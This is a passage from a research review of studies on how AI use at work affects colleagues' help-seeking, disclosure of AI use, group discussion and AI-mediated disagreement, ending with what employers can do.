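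Together, these results suggest that help-seeking would be roughly 0.09 points lower with shared AI use than without AI, and 0.39 points lower with private use. Visibility might therefore remove most of the harm, but this is uncertain because the study had no scenes in which people worked without AI in a shared workspace. Such a workspace might make people readier to ask for help whatever tools they use, because colleagues can already see the problem. In that case, AI might still reduce help-seeking as much in shared workspaces as in private ones.

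Participants' reasons are consistent with this, because most would apply to any shared record of work. One person could ask for help without having "to explain it from scratch". Another was more comfortable asking because the record showed that they had tried to solve the problem first. Only the third reason was specific to AI. Colleagues already knew about the AI use, so there was nothing awkward to admit.

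Letting AI do the whole task, instead of only assisting, raised help-seeking by 0.04 points. Giving the AI access to company documents and past projects lowered it by 0.03. Neither difference was statistically significant, and a rough calculation from the published p-values rules out falls of more than about 0.02 points in the first case and 0.08 in the second. Chow and colleagues suggest that once people feel AI has met their need, how it did so hardly matters. In their exploratory analysis, company knowledge seemed to make people feel more connected when they were checking work and less connected when they were searching for facts, but they treat this as tentative.

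Delegation could still harm relationships in another way, since readers trusted "JT" much less when AI had written his whole email. The trial at the European technology services firm doesn't contradict the result on company knowledge, because it compared a company-specific assistant with no assistant, not with a general chatbot.

Visibility can also shift work onto colleagues. An employee might spend five minutes explaining a problem to a colleague, who spends the same five minutes listening. In a shared workspace she can tag him instead, and he may need ten minutes to read her long exchange with the AI. The total time is the same, but he now spends all of it. Chow and colleagues warn that this could add to collaborative overload, and suggest that the AI should summarise the exchange and help her ask a clear question.

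An audience can also change how people use AI. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 US remote workers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations, with the prospect of a longer contract that depended on an evaluator's feedback. In the paper's 2025 version, workers switched from their first answer to the AI's in 30.5% of cases, but in only 26.2% when the evaluator could see how much they relied on it. Their performance fell as a result. Their fear of being judged for relying on AI was reasonable, because when workers evaluated others, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

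In the scenes used by Chow and colleagues, the coworkers were peers with no say over anyone's contract. If managers can also read a shared workspace, people may treat it as surveillance and take their most basic questions, which new employees most need to ask another person, to a private chatbot on their phones.

### Hidden use and learning from colleagues

People who hide their use of AI make it harder for colleagues to learn from them. Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, interviewed 19 knowledge workers between December 2024 and January 2025. All used AI at least weekly, and none worked for an organisation that banned it.

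Many people had learned about AI from colleagues. A software engineer heard in a team meeting that others used Copilot to test small parts of a program, which hadn't occurred to him. An accountant still checked AI's answers with colleagues. AI gave these people a new reason to talk to their colleagues, though they may have less need to as the tools become familiar and make fewer mistakes.

Others kept quiet about using AI. A trainee solicitor avoided the subject with older colleagues, who she thought looked down on AI. A cybersecurity engineer said nothing because her employer's policy was still a draft. Some removed the signs of AI out of professional pride. One lecturer avoided words such as "delves", which he had learned to spot in students' work. A data analyst would happily have explained her methods, but her colleagues only wanted the answer.

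People who fear being judged for using AI have some reason to. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* describes an experiment in which 961 US knowledge workers rated colleagues on identical work. They were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague for a high-visibility project if that colleague disclosed using AI. Atlassian sells software for teamwork, but the result agrees with the academic experiments on disclosure.

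Hiding AI use can even keep colleagues in contact. A social media manager in Xia and colleagues' study used AI to fix a colleague's spreadsheet formula and didn't tell her. "She thought I was a genius", he said, and he liked the idea that people would keep coming to him. If he had told her, she might have taken her next formula to a chatbot instead. But with the AI use hidden, she learned nothing about how to solve the problem, and she may trust him less if she finds out.

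Hidden AI use also makes research harder. Xia and colleagues cite work in which people reported up to 40% less AI use for themselves than for others. A survey that compares users with non-users will therefore count some users as non-users, which tends to make any difference between the groups look smaller than it is.

### Suggestions for the writer or for the group

AI that helps people write can consider only the writer's aims or also the readers' views. Huq and colleagues compared the two in an experiment with 711 people in 80 online sessions, most held in July and August 2025. Participants discussed a political topic in groups of three or four over four three-minute rounds. After each round, they could stay in their group, join another or start a new one.

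GPT-4o suggested messages to some participants. In the individual version, the AI knew only the user's own opinion and was instructed to reinforce it, "even if it is divisive". In the relational version, it also knew the other group members' opinions and was instructed to acknowledge their points and find common ground while staying true to the user's view. The message counts in the table are estimates calculated from the published differences.

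| | No AI | Individual suggestions | Relational suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent per person | 19 | 26 | 22 |
| Messages people wrote themselves | 19 | 14 | 14 |
| Tone compared with no AI (scale from −1 to 1) | – | +0.05 | +0.14 |
| Segregation by opinion after four rounds | Little change | Little change | Down 0.135 |

Both versions led people to send more messages but write about a quarter fewer themselves. When people used a suggestion, they sent it unchanged 96% of the time. With relational suggestions, the messages people wrote themselves also became slightly more positive, so they seem to have picked up the AI's tone.

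About a third of people changed groups after each round, with or without AI suggestions. But those with relational suggestions ended up in groups with more varied opinions, and very few participants had changed their minds. People with individual suggestions gained conversation partners faster than those without AI, so a company that counted only how many people its employees talked to would have preferred the individual version, even though the groups grew further apart in opinion.

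Comparing the two versions probably exaggerates the danger of ordinary writing tools, because few companies would tell an assistant to be divisive. Relational suggestions also reduced segregation compared with no AI, so their benefit doesn't depend on that instruction. But employees usually can't leave their team after three minutes. Someone who dislikes a discussion at work may just stop contributing, which this experiment wasn't designed to detect. A relational assistant would also need to know what each colleague thinks, and people may not want their employer's software to keep a record of their views.

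### AI between people who disagree

An AI mediator writes its own messages to both sides. The best-known example is the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In a test with 5,734 people, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the participants' views often moved closer together (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*).

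Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* Each member of a small group writes down an opinion. One language model drafts several possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines these predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the group the winner. Members then write criticisms, and the process runs again. After this second round, the system tended to give minority views more weight than their numbers warranted.

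The members of a group write to the AI rather than to each other, so two departments could agree on a statement about a shared budget without anyone learning who in the other department is reasonable or easy to work with. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's related objection that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation.

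When people do talk to each other, the benefits of an AI mediator are less clear. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three held five-minute discussions to decide how to divide real money among charities. In the larger of two studies, 225 groups held discussions with two kinds of AI facilitator and also without one. Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, which was already high. People said the AI made discussions more inclusive, but they took part no more equally than without it, and each group sent 14 messages instead of 15.

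The facilitators also changed where the money went. One charity's share was 5.5 percentage points lower with one facilitator and 3.8 points lower with the other. Parisi and colleagues think this happened because the AI kept repeating members' proposals, including unusual ones, which made them seem more reasonable. Most people still preferred having a facilitator, so a team might welcome AI into its meetings without noticing that its decisions had shifted.

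Heated disputes leave more room for improvement. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people played a seller arguing with a buyer about a refund for a basketball shirt, with an AI mediator, an inexperienced human mediator or no mediator. Negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the AI stepped in, but didn't fall significantly with a human mediator. The AI also suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators.

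Even so, 47% of the disputes with an AI mediator ended with someone walking away, compared with 54% without a mediator and 58% with a human one. These differences could easily be due to chance, but with only 50 to 59 disputes in each group, the experiment could also have missed a real improvement. A bigger problem is that the buyer was always an AI, so the experiment shows that a mediator can calm one person's language, but not that two colleagues would get on better the next day. Another language model scored the emotions, and its scores agreed only moderately with people's ratings of anger and hardly at all with their ratings of fear.

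AI can also speak for someone who is afraid to disagree. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". In one condition, the AI raised its own objections to the majority's view, which improved the atmosphere and made people more satisfied. In another, the junior could also send objections privately to the AI, which reworded and posted them as its own.

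This second system was meant to protect juniors, and it did lead them to take part more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied. Perhaps they disliked watching the seniors dismiss their ideas as a machine's without being able to defend them. There were only 24 juniors, and the researchers had assigned the ranks at random, so the result may not hold where seniority is real. If it does, the system would also deprive a new employee of credit for her good objections, when she most needs colleagues to learn what she can do.

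A less intrusive option is for AI to coach people before they meet. *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (2026) reports a laboratory study of an AI agent that talked to people before a meeting but, unlike the mediators, stayed out of the meeting itself. One participant then tried to let others speak more, and another tried to contribute more. Participation seems to have become more equal, but the study had only seven groups.

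### What employers can do

Some advisers recommend giving AI to whole teams at once, and two experiments offer indirect reasons to expect this to help. In the Bonn experiment, people gave less to the group when others might use AI and they could not, so unequal access may cause resentment. In the Copilot trial, most participants had few coworkers with the tool, and their shared routines hardly changed. But neither experiment compared whole-team adoption with scattered adoption. A company could do so by randomly assigning AI to everyone, half the members or nobody on each team, and then counting how often colleagues ask each other for help.

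The evidence for protected mentoring time is also indirect. At the online retailer, juniors who sat near their teammates got more feedback and built lasting skill, but that study tested seating rather than scheduled mentoring. A junior whose program crashes on Monday may have forgotten her question by a mentoring session on Friday. Helping juniors also reduced the senior engineers' own output, so mentoring time is protected only if the employer expects less output from senior staff.

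Chow and colleagues suggest making a conversation with a colleague a regular step in work done with AI, much as software teams review each other's code. They would start with brainstorming and with novices, who find it hardest to tell whether polished output is any good. They also want managers to make clear that it is fine to ask a colleague something AI could have answered. Both ideas are sensible, but they are recommendations rather than findings.

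General training and encouragement may not be enough to increase help-seeking. In the scenes with AI, help-seeking was no higher among people whose employers trained them to use AI or encouraged its use. It was also no higher in teams where people felt safe to take risks, although Chow and colleagues believe the benefits of shared workspaces depend on such safety. These comparisons are between people in different organisations, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if one employer changed its policy.

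Researchers have tested rules about writing more directly, with discouraging results. In an additional experiment in May 2026, Huq and colleagues showed 154 people a permanent reminder to acknowledge others' points and use a cooperative tone. Their messages became slightly more positive, but they sorted themselves by opinion just as people without the reminder did. Requiring people to disclose AI use has a different drawback, since trust fell in Schilke and Reimann's experiments even when disclosure was mandatory. Xia and colleagues recommend that employers work out disclosure standards with their staff, which might reduce the stigma, but they didn't test this.

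A ban on AI in personal messages could backfire if nobody can enforce it. Suppose everyone in the thank-you note example has AI and the company bans it for these notes. Caring employees obey and put 4 units of effort into each note, while indifferent employees break the rule and put in 1. Readers get notes from both groups and are still only 50% sure that a sender cares, so the caring employees put in 3 extra units of effort per note for no benefit. Asking people to explain their work, as some Google Summer of Code mentors did, avoids this problem and gets two people talking.
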